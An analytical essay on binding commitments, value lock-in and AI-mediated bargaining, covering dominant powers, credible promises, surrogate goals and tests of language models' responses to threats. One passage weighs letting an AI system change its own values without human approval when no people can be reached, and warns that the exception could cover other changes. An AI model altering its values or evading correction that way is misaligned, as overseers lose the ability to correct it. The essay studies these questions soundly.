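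Elkins and colleagues point to a cause of failure that isn't on the list. They argue that constitutions fail when wars, crises and other shocks make their limits too burdensome to obey, and that constitutions which can adapt last longer. A rule enforced by AI could still become a bad fit for the world, and people would then be unable to get rid of it. Replacing a constitution can be a disaster, as it was in Brazil in 1937, but it has also let countries escape mistakes that their founders had tried to make permanent.

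*AGI and Lock-in* describes what a very conservative institution might do if new experiences or arguments led its AI systems to doubt its principles. It could keep such experiences and arguments away from them. In the extreme case, it could halt all reasoning that might change its values, including progress in philosophy, or even technological progress, so that no unfamiliar questions arose. This would prevent the reflection that Ord and MacAskill want to come first. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses the hope that few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions.

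The founders would still decide how much room to leave for change. An AI system that faithfully enforced Germany's Basic Law would have to let the German people replace it. If an AI system had enforced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States could still have left on six months' notice.

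## Does a dominant power need to bind itself?

Binding commitments are useful mainly because they change what rivals do. A dominant power, which no rival can resist, therefore seems to have no reason to make them. Without them, it could change course whenever it learned something new.

Such a power could also safely wait before binding itself. In the earlier example of a society deciding whether to lock in its values, the main reason not to reflect first was the risk of a hostile takeover in the meantime. Without rivals, that risk would be close to zero, so even a confident ruler should reflect first.

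MacAskill accepts part of this argument. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, he says that even a global dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on what to value, but he doubts that one would. He thinks the people most likely to seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. And if medicine could extend life indefinitely, a dictator would have a selfish reason to entrench himself, because he would enjoy the benefits for much longer.

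This description fits a lone dictator better than a coalition of countries, which MacAskill thinks could also become dominant. But neither of his reasons depends on rivals. A dominant power may want to close off its own options, and people who aren't its rivals may still need to believe its promises.

### Winning supporters before victory

Nobody starts out dominant, so a rising power may need allies. It could win them by agreeing in advance to share power, as in the deals Moorhouse proposes. It also needs people to fight or work for it, and they will worry that it won't reward them once it has won and no longer needs them.

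Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) models a leader who recruits captains to fight for control of an island. The winner collects the island's revenue until the next challenger arrives, when he needs his captains again. Between battles, he is tempted to keep their pay for himself. If each captain deals with him alone and can't see how he treats the others, he can credibly promise to pay only a small force, or none. He does better if the captains meet in a court, where they would all find out if he cheated one of them.

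A weak court can only refuse to fight for the leader when the next challenger comes, while a strong court can remove him immediately. In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives about every five years, and each side has 30 captains. The captains cost 75 a year, which leaves the leader 15. Keeping his promises is worth 100 to him, after allowing for delay and the risk of defeat. Cheating would be worth 360 if he could keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger defeated him. A weak court therefore can't keep him honest, but a strong court can, because he would lose everything by cheating. The leader benefits from being easy to remove, because otherwise the captains would not fight for him.

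In the model, a leader with a weak court can also credibly promise less as challenges become rarer. The share of revenue he can promise is at most *pλ*/(*δ* + *λ*), where *p* is his chance of winning a battle, *λ* is the expected number of challenges a year, and *δ* is the rate at which he discounts the future. If he discounts at 5% a year and has even odds in battle, the limit is 40% with a challenge every five years, about 8% with one every hundred years, and zero if no challenge will ever come. A strong court can enforce a promise without challengers. By Myerson's formulas, the leader in his example could promise 75% of the revenue even if nobody challenged him after the first battle.

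People who help a power to become dominant should therefore ask whether they could still remove it afterwards. Meng makes a similar point about dictatorships in *Accessing the State*, arguing that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers.

Myerson acknowledges that rulers such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorized their own courtiers. He considers these cases exceptions in which early supporters misjudged what their leader would do. Supporters of a leader with advanced AI could easily make the same mistake if they didn't foresee that automated forces would make them dispensable.

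### Lenders and investors

A ruler who no longer needs soldiers may still want people to invest. In an invented example, he can either tax a country's businesses at 40 units a year forever, or seize them for 500 units and get nothing more, because nobody will invest again. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, the taxes are worth 800 units and he leaves the businesses alone. At 10%, they are worth 400, so he seizes them.

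In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast argue that war made early modern rulers impatient, because a king who might lose his throne cared less about whether anyone would lend to him later. James I of England borrowed almost £100,000 for one year in 1617, paid the first year's interest and then refused to repay the loan. His lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William III, the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent or dismiss judges who displeased it. The threat of removal gave William a reason to respect these limits. In return, Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to stabilize the government's finances and fight France. Parliament couldn't freely plunder the country either, because only the Crown could propose spending and the courts were independent of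 both.

Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders had come to trust the government.

Researchers disagree about how much the new constitution achieved. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that interest rates fluctuated with wars and political instability. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more bodies a veto can make a government's promises more credible, depending on which interests the parties represent. Cox (2012) agrees with North and Weingast about access to credit, but notes that other scholars see no sharp change in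 many areas.

Even if North and Weingast are right, their argument gives a dominant power less reason to bind itself than William had, because he needed loans to fight a rival. A power without rivals has no such wars to pay for. Because it is secure, it can also wait for future taxes, and its interest in them might be enough to stop it from seizing property. But investors would have to rely on that interest, because nobody could remove the ruler if he changed his mind.

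### Successors and later selves

A ruler with no rivals may still want to bind his successors, because they could abandon his project. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. As an illustration, if each new leader had a 20% chance of abandoning the founder's project, the project would have only a 33% chance of surviving five successions.

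A ruler who could live and govern indefinitely would have no successors to worry about, but he might distrust his later self. He could lock in his current values, like the religious follower in MacAskill's example. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that almost nobody may want to build an extremely stable institution with a goal they could never change. If so, rulers would be much more willing to bind their successors than to bind themselves.

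Competition inside a dominant power could weaken that reluctance. MacAskill suggests that an extremist might make his support for his party irrevocable to show his loyalty. If party members competed to prove their loyalty, they could end up in a commitment race even though their party had no rivals.

Even a ruler whose values never change can benefit from binding himself. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described time inconsistency, a problem in which a government will later have good reason to abandon the plan that is best today. One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain.

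In an example with invented numbers, families who move to a flood plain gain 10 units in total if a dam protects them and lose 50 if it doesn't. The dam costs the government 30. The government prefers that nobody move there, so it announces that it won't build a dam. But once the families arrive, the dam would make them 60 units better off, so a government that cares about them will build it. The families foresee this and move, and society ends up 20 units worse off than if the land had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself not to build the dam, the families would stay away.

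Having no rivals doesn't help this government, because its problem is that its own citizens can predict what it will do. But it only needs to commit to a rule about dams on one flood plain. Time inconsistency gives a dominant power reasons to adopt many such limited rules, but no reason to fix its ultimate goals.

### What the winners of major wars did

The closest historical parallels to a newly dominant power are states that won major wars. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) says that such a state can either dominate other states, abandon them, or turn its advantage into a lasting order that they will accept. To build that order, it has to overcome their fear that it will dominate or abandon them.

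Ikenberry argues that since 1815, leading states have increasingly created institutions that also limit their own power. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions, which helped manage the world economy. It also signed a security treaty with Japan.

In this bargain, the winner gives up some immediate gains for an order that may continue to favour it after its lead has shrunk. Weaker states accept that order because it limits how far the winner can exploit them. Ikenberry thinks a larger gap in power makes the bargain easier to reach, since the winner has more restraint to offer and the others have more to fear. The simple argument about rivals predicts the opposite. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly than other states.

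But the winner may not bind itself very tightly. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to lock other countries in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions such as NATO effectively limit a dominant state's power. The leading state can also leave a treaty, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Since 1969, NATO's founding treaty has allowed any member to withdraw on a year's notice.

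A country that leaves an alliance can still lose bases, trade and trust. Those losses may restrain a state that values these things, but a power that no combination of others could resist would need them less. Ikenberry later reconsidered his argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), in light of the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order.

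The United States was also not dominant in the strict sense after 1945, because it wanted allies against the Soviet Union. Ikenberry replies that the institutions had a purpose partly independent of the Cold War. They survived the Soviet collapse, which left the United States further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. But some realists, who explain international order mainly by power, think other countries didn't resist because resistance would have been hopeless. If they are right, the United States could have avoided resistance without binding itself.

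### What AI changes

Rulers want their subjects to accept their rule partly because force is expensive. In an invented example, a dominant power can take 60 of the 100 units its subjects produce each year, but it must spend 30 on soldiers and police to do so. If it binds itself to take only 40, its subjects cooperate and policing costs 5. It then keeps 35 units, compared with 30 if it uses force. If AI cuts the cost of policing by four-fifths in both cases, the power keeps 54 units by using force and 39 by binding itself.

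If loyal AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need the human cooperation that Vargas depended on in Brazil. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a sufficiently powerful regime could defeat any rebellion by the rest of the population. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a 2025 paper on the related danger that a small group could use AI to seize power.

Automation would leave Myerson's leader with no captains to pay and no court that could remove him. He would have less need to make promises, and people would have less reason to believe him. If AI systems also did most of the labor, he could ignore investors too. Engineers who could disable or retrain the systems might become a new court, but he would have a strong reason to take away their power to do so.

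AI could also make it easier for a ruler to bind himself. A ruler whom nobody could remove might put AI systems that he couldn't override in charge of enforcing a promise. If he wanted people to trust him, these systems would help by making his promise credible, as the threat of removal did for William III. He would still have to give up what he promised not to take. The power in the example gives up 20 units a year by taking 40 instead of 60, however easily AI enforces the limit.

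A ruler makes no such sacrifice when he binds his successors to his own ideology. The main obstacle has been that he couldn't make them obey after his death. AI might remove that obstacle. It could therefore give a dominant power less reason to guarantee other people's rights while making it easier to preserve its own values permanently.

Even leaders with no ideology to preserve might move toward lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that AI could speed up technological and political change so much that a single year would bring a great deal of turmoil. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe and keep power for the rest of their natural lives might therefore have to make society far more stable than it would otherwise be. Once they had built the necessary institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort. This would be one way to reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape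 velocity.

### Who could change course

Dominant powers and groups of rivals would face different obstacles to revising a commitment.

| | Dominant power | Multipolar world |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can revise it** | The ruler, unless he can no longer override its enforcers | The parties together, or one that is able to break it |
| **Who wants to** | Perhaps many people, but only the ruler's wishes count | Some parties, while those who profit from the terms resist |
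| **How many must consent** | One person or a ruling group | Often every party |
| **What else could force a change** | Very little | Competition, conquest or the example of other countries |

A dominant power has an advantage when one decision binds everybody. The ten countries in the earlier example had only a 35% chance of all agreeing to a sensible revision, so a single ruler would do better if his own chance of agreeing were higher than 35%. An open-minded ruler's chance might easily be higher, but a ruler who had fixed his own values might never agree.

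A multipolar world has an advantage when countries can revise their commitments separately. Suppose a single ruler of the world has a 30% chance of eventually adopting good values. If the world instead has ten independent countries, each with the same 30% chance, there is a 97% chance that at least one will adopt them. Each country is no more likely than the single ruler to adopt good values, but the others might learn from those that do.

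Rivals also have more reason than a dominant power to bind themselves. Myerson imagines two peasants who arrive at the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight, so they are playing Chicken. A ruler whom both recognize can settle the matter by saying who may claim it, and each obeys because he expects the other to. Great powers have no such ruler, so they would probably make more binding commitments than a dominant power would. But outsiders would find it much harder to overturn a dominant power's commitments.

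*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant power might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength or settling uninhabited parts of space. People might be free to debate anything they liked and still have no way to change the power's course.

If a coalition became dominant, the number of people whose consent mattered might also shrink. Myerson compares groups run by a single leader with oligarchies. In his example, rival leaders each recruit 30 captains, but rival oligarchies settle at 18 members, because each new member takes an equal share of the revenue. If challenges come less than once every 20 years, oligarchs always prefer a smaller group than they expect their rivals to have.

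His model covers groups preparing to fight, so it doesn't directly describe a coalition that has already won. But the members of such a coalition would have a similar incentive to exclude each other, since they would no longer need each other's help against a rival. The coalition of democracies that MacAskill prefers to a single dominant country would therefore need to agree on protections against exclusion before it won, and make sure its members could still enforce them afterwards.

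## Can a commitment win the bargain and stay open to revision?

Rivals have more reason than a dominant power to bind themselves, and they may have to do it before they know what they will want later. They would like their commitments to change what others do now but still let them correct mistakes. But if one side's commitment has a way out, another side that knows about it will try to make them use it. If a government insists on 60 of 100 units "unless circumstances change", the other side can refuse to settle and keep arguing that circumstances have changed.

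### Changing a contract by agreement

A commitment that its maker can drop without anyone else's consent has almost no effect. Suppose the government can abandon its demand for 60 units without penalty, and its rival offers 45. The government must choose between 45 and nothing, so it takes 45. The rival expects this, so it has no reason to offer 60.

Schelling saw that a promise the parties can cancel only by mutual consent is different, because whoever relies on it can refuse to release the other side. But the chance to renegotiate can still weaken the penalty meant to enforce the promise. In a hypothetical example, a state would gain 20 by breaking an agreement but would then have to destroy 30 of its own resources. The penalty exceeds the gain, but destroying the resources after a breach would help nobody, so the state can pay its partner to waive the penalty. If they split the 30 saved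 evenly, the state pays 15 and still comes out 5 ahead. With an even split, the penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter a breach.

Economists call contract terms "renegotiation-proof" if the parties would never all want to change them. A rule that the state must pay the 30 to its partner would qualify, since the partner would lose by waiving it.

The same problem affects a device in Moorhouse's paper for Forethought. Two governments could each give AI systems the means to damage their own country if it broke the deal between them. But if the two governments could jointly switch the systems off, a country that had just broken the deal could pay the other to agree to switch them off.

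### Expiry dates and small stakes

Moorhouse's 20-year deal could set off a race to be the stronger side when it expires. It also gives both sides less reason to behave well as that date approaches. In the earlier example of a deal worth 100 a year, a side that cheated secretly gained an extra 50 in the year before the other side noticed, then lost 20 a year to retaliation, so cheating was a bad idea with decades left. But if the deal ends on a known date, and nothing afterwards depends on how anyone behaved, a side gains by cheating with three years left, because the two years of retaliation that follow take away only 40. Each side then expects the other to cheat in those last three years anyway, so it has nothing to lose by cheating with four years left. The same reasoning then applies with five years left, and so on back to the start of the deal.

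A random end date would avoid this. If a lottery has a 10% chance of ending the deal each year, the deal lasts ten years on average, but a cheater can't count on escaping retaliation. If each side values a benefit 5% less for every year it has to wait, a cheater gains 50 and loses the equivalent of about 118. But the deal might end next year, before anyone has learned anything.

Moorhouse also suggests capping what people can stake, at perhaps 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. He proposes this for individuals, but a small stake could work well for great powers too. The table applies the idea to his main example, in which two powers have equal chances of winning 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. The winner gives the loser part of its prize, and the last column shows what the arrangement is worth to each side before the outcome is known, if both are as cautious as he assumes.

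| Share of the prize the winner hands over | What the loser ends up with | Worth to each side now, in certain units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 101 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,001 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 5,001 | 5,000 |

Handing over a tenth of the prize provides about three-fifths of the benefit of an even split. The winner would also gain only 1,000 units by breaking its word, instead of 5,000. However, it would decide alone what to do with the other 9,000. The cap limits the harm from a badly judged deal, but it doesn't restrain a winner with poor judgment.

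Another of his safeguards is to let early deals settle only who owns resources, not what the owners use them for. That would leave the most important questions open to reflection, at least by the owners.

### Voiding rules

Courts already release people from contracts they made under duress or by mistake, and from some that are grossly unfair, but not from contracts that merely show poor judgment. Moorhouse would go further and void a deal if one side had seriously misjudged its terms, given what it could have known at the time. The parties could name a future AI model to decide whether this had happened. He thinks the law might have to require such a clause, because the people most likely to make a disastrous deal are unlikely to ask for one.

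The judge would have to tell a real mistake from ordinary regret, because anyone who loses a bet has a reason to claim that he misunderstood the odds. Suppose 5% of deals are real mistakes, and everyone who loses by a deal asks for release. If the judge voided 90% of the mistaken deals and only 10% of the sound ones, about two-thirds of the voided deals would still be sound. A party to a sound deal would also know that it had a one-in-ten chance of losing its protection just when it needed it.

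### Triggers that neither side controls

Revision is harder to abuse if it depends on an outside event. Under contract law, a court may release a shopkeeper from a multi-year lease on a neon sign if a war starts and the government bans lighting at night. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets states withdraw from some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. But a state can't use this rule if its own breach caused the change or if the treaty establishes a boundary. The boundary exception could matter for a treaty dividing up space.

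Even an outside trigger weakens a commitment if the trigger is likely enough. Suppose one side demands 60 of 100 units but will accept an even split if an independent survey changes the estimated value of what is being divided. A rival that gives in now gets 40. If it waits a year, it loses 5% of that, or 2 units, but gains 10 if the survey releases the other side from its demand. So the rival should wait if the chance of release is more than about one in five a year.

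New moral knowledge would be a useful trigger, but it is hard to define. Moorhouse would have an AI model judge moral questions, provided it passed agreed tests of fairness and rigour. The model could also declare the deal void. He concedes that the parties would end up negotiating over which model to use and how to word its question. A party that owned the leading AI company would have an obvious advantage in those talks.

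### Committing to a procedure

Nobody can list every way advanced AI might change the world. When people write contracts about an unpredictable future, they often bind themselves to accept a decision someone will make later. They may give one side an option, use a broad standard such as "reasonable efforts", or appoint an arbitrator. MacAskill's answer to his lock-in paradox is similar, since he would fix how society deliberates and leave its conclusions open.

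Two powers could guarantee each side a minimum share and leave the rest to a later procedure. In an extension of Moorhouse's example, each is guaranteed 30% of the 10,000 units, and a panel will award the remaining 40% in twenty years. Even if each side expects the panel to award that whole 40% to one of them, at even odds, the arrangement is worth as much to each as a certain 4,580 units or so, compared with 5,000 for an immediate even split. Leaving 40% of the total undecided therefore lowers the deal's value to each side by only about 8%.

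Both sides might accept this procedure partly because it doesn't win either of them a larger share. But it works only if it is enforced, and by the time the panel meets, one power may be strong enough to ignore its ruling or insist on its own reading of a vague standard. The more discretion a deal leaves for later, the more it may favour whichever side is stronger by then.

In one of Moorhouse's proposals, both countries build an impartial military force, run by AI systems designed to enforce the deal. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable prize in politics to capture. He thinks AI systems that both sides had designed could be much harder to capture. The designers could instruct the force to carry out the panel's later decisions as well as the original terms. But if both governments had to approve any change to those instructions, either could block a correction.

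### Keeping the demand and changing the fight

Two sides can also keep their demands and change what happens when those demands clash. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers players who each send a representative to play a game for them. By default, the players tell their representatives to play as well as possible. They could instead agree to tell them to use only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently from the players themselves. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves all the players better off however the representatives would have played.

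One such change is a surrogate goal, which directs threats at something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob has told his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100, she can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is equally likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. If, for illustration, the adverts would have cost him $1,000 and the agent refuses three threats in ten, his expected loss from adverts falls from $300 per threat to zero.

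Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but this would change how it deals with people who have never heard of surrogate goals. Or he could make it care slightly more about the burned money, which is how DiGiovanni describes the method. Either way, Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. This should be easier to arrange than proof of an ordinary threat, because she loses nothing by cooperating.

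Another method is to simulate a war and honour the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight instead of their armies, as a partial precedent. In a hypothetical example, two sides with even odds of winning a war dispute 100 units. War would destroy 60 and leave the winner with 40, so each side expects 20. If they simulate the war instead and the winner takes all 100, each expects 50.

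But the loser of the simulation gets nothing, so it might prefer a real war in which it still had a chance. The two sides could reduce this temptation by giving the simulated winner 75 and the loser 25. Each side would still expect 50 beforehand, and the loser would do better to accept 25 than to fight a war with an expected payoff of 20.

### Would cheaper conflict raise demands?

Just as people with insurance may take more risks, a side that no longer fears war may demand more. In the demand game, for example, suppose each side either commits to demanding 70 units or stays flexible, and a clash leads to the war just described. In the stable mixture, each side commits two-thirds of the time, they fight 44% of the time, and each averages about 37 units. If they simulate their wars instead of fighting them, and otherwise bargain exactly as before, each averages 50.

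But two parties that honour simulations have no reason to bargain exactly as before. A flexible side that used to accept 30 units, because war was worth only 20, would now refuse them, because a simulation is worth 50. Both sides would therefore always commit. This does no harm between the two of them. But if one of them also always committed against a rival that fought real wars and still committed two-thirds of the time, those two would fight 67% of the time instead of 44%.

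A side may refuse to take part in the safe Pareto improvement if it fears that its counterpart would then bargain harder. The proposed answer is participation independence, meaning that a party demands the same whether or not its counterpart takes part. Joining then can't weaken the counterpart's bargaining position. In the example, both sides would have to keep their commitment rate at two-thirds, and a flexible side would still have to accept 30 units.

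DiGiovanni also discusses a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence. A party that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins meets the first condition. But it fails the stricter one if it chose 60% only because it expected the counterpart to join, and would otherwise have demanded 50%. The higher demand could then cause conflict if the counterpart stays out. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

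### When each side would agree

An arrangement that benefits everyone can still fail if each side fears what the others will do with it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies parties that bargain by submitting programs, as in Tennenholtz's games. In a research agenda, DiGiovanni explains the conditions under which each party would choose to take part.

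The argument assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing its choice first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the argument may not need this assumption. Each party must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, which Clippy had difficulty doing with Friendly.

Each party must also not expect rivals that stay out to punish it for taking part. The argument that they won't is that a party can offer its fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder against it, so a rival that did would lose the benefit. But a rival might overlook this condition and treat anyone who uses these methods as easy to exploit.

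Finally, the parties may want different improvements. One might propose a simulated war and the other a coin toss, and this disagreement would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and his co-authors propose that each side offer a set of fallbacks, none of which gives its rival more than the rival would have got by conceding. If both sides demand 70, conceding is worth 30, so each can expect about 30, compared with 20 from war. This is less than the 50 from a simulated war, but it gives neither side a new reason to hold out.

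Some safe Pareto improvements need less inspection. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens. One kind is disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions. For example, two powers that might fight over control of a region could promise not to use doomsday devices. Neither would need to read the other's code to notice a breach, but they would notice it too late to help anyone.

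### How early commitments could rule these methods out

DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he thinks earlier decisions could prevent this. The simplest such decision is to commit to a demand and a punishment with no exceptions. If one system has bound itself to set off a doomsday device whenever a rival refuses it 80% of the resources, it can't later agree to a less destructive fight.

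The order of decisions may also matter. An actor that adopts a surrogate goal first has a reason to set moderate demands, because it now cares about the threats those demands will provoke. If it sets its demands first, it can make reckless ones, knowing that it will later redirect any threats at something harmless. Others may foresee this and refuse to cooperate. Surrogate goals might therefore work only if actors adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, which gives actors another reason to hurry.

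Sensible safety rules could also do damage by preventing an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, developers might forbid the system to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could give it. DiGiovanni would add an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any people. He thinks this would add little risk, but developers would have to be sure that the system couldn't use the exception as cover for other changes.

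### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money exactly as they would an ordinary threat. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost.

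A simple instruction to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training the model on examples and dividing the task among three separate conversations both worked much better, and about equally well. In the first conversation, the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it responded to the rewritten threat without knowing that the original was harmless, since that knowledge might have made it more willing to refuse.

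The three-conversation method also had the fewest side effects. To check for these, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. They had worried, for instance, that a model might start campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were old by then. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write instructions that produced more varied and sensible behaviour before they could run the main tests. The results therefore show that a surrogate goal can copy a model's responses to threats, however good or bad those responses are, but not that a real threatener would trust the copy.

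The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes initial work on testing whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) says which failures he considers clear enough to count. He has the impression, which he presents as anecdotal, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of explanation. He is also unsure how much we can learn about later models by testing current ones.

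### Leaving room for what nobody had thought of

An actor may commit without having thought of a possibility that would have changed its mind. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish this unawareness from uncertainty. A player who doesn't know which card comes next is uncertain, while one who has never heard of an important rule is unaware.

Their example is a game of Chicken. Alice is updateless, so she follows the policy that looked best at the start. The other driver predicts her perfectly, and she expects him to swerve if her policy is always to go straight. She has not considered that he might be crazy and go straight whatever she does. That possibility occurs to her only when she sees him going straight.

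A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to a crazy driver at the start, had she thought of it. In the paper's version of the game, she gets 0 if he swerves, −1 if she swerves and −10 if they crash. If the probability was above one in ten, her best policy would have been to swerve, so she swerves now. She is still following the policy she should have chosen before the game began, rather than simply giving in to what she sees.

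But a sane driver who predicts this can go straight on purpose, to make Alice think of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always choose the policy that is best according to the agent's improved understanding and always avoid this kind of exploitation. They consider a rule under which the agent revises only when nobody could exploit the revision, but they prefer to accept some exploitation. In their example, the stricter rule makes Alice crash into a driver who really is crazy.

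Alice might do better by leaving her response partly to chance. With the Chicken payoffs used at the start of this reference, a driver who swerves while she goes straight gets −1. Suppose she commits to keep going straight one time in five when he does, and to reconsider the other four times. He then gets −1.2 on average by going straight, so a sane driver who knows her policy swerves. She wins that encounter, and against a crazy driver she crashes one time in five instead of every time. If a crash gives −1,000 instead of −10, she needs to hold her course only about one time in 500. She has to leave the choice to a device she can't override, because when the moment came she would always rather swerve.

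Competition might still push open-minded agents to adopt fixed policies. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent might do so because a fixed policy takes fewer resources to follow, or because others can simulate it more easily and so are more likely to believe it. The agent might also fear being led to beliefs or preferences that it currently rejects. They leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its beliefs. An AI system that revised only its beliefs about other drivers could avoid many crashes and still pursue its original goals forever.
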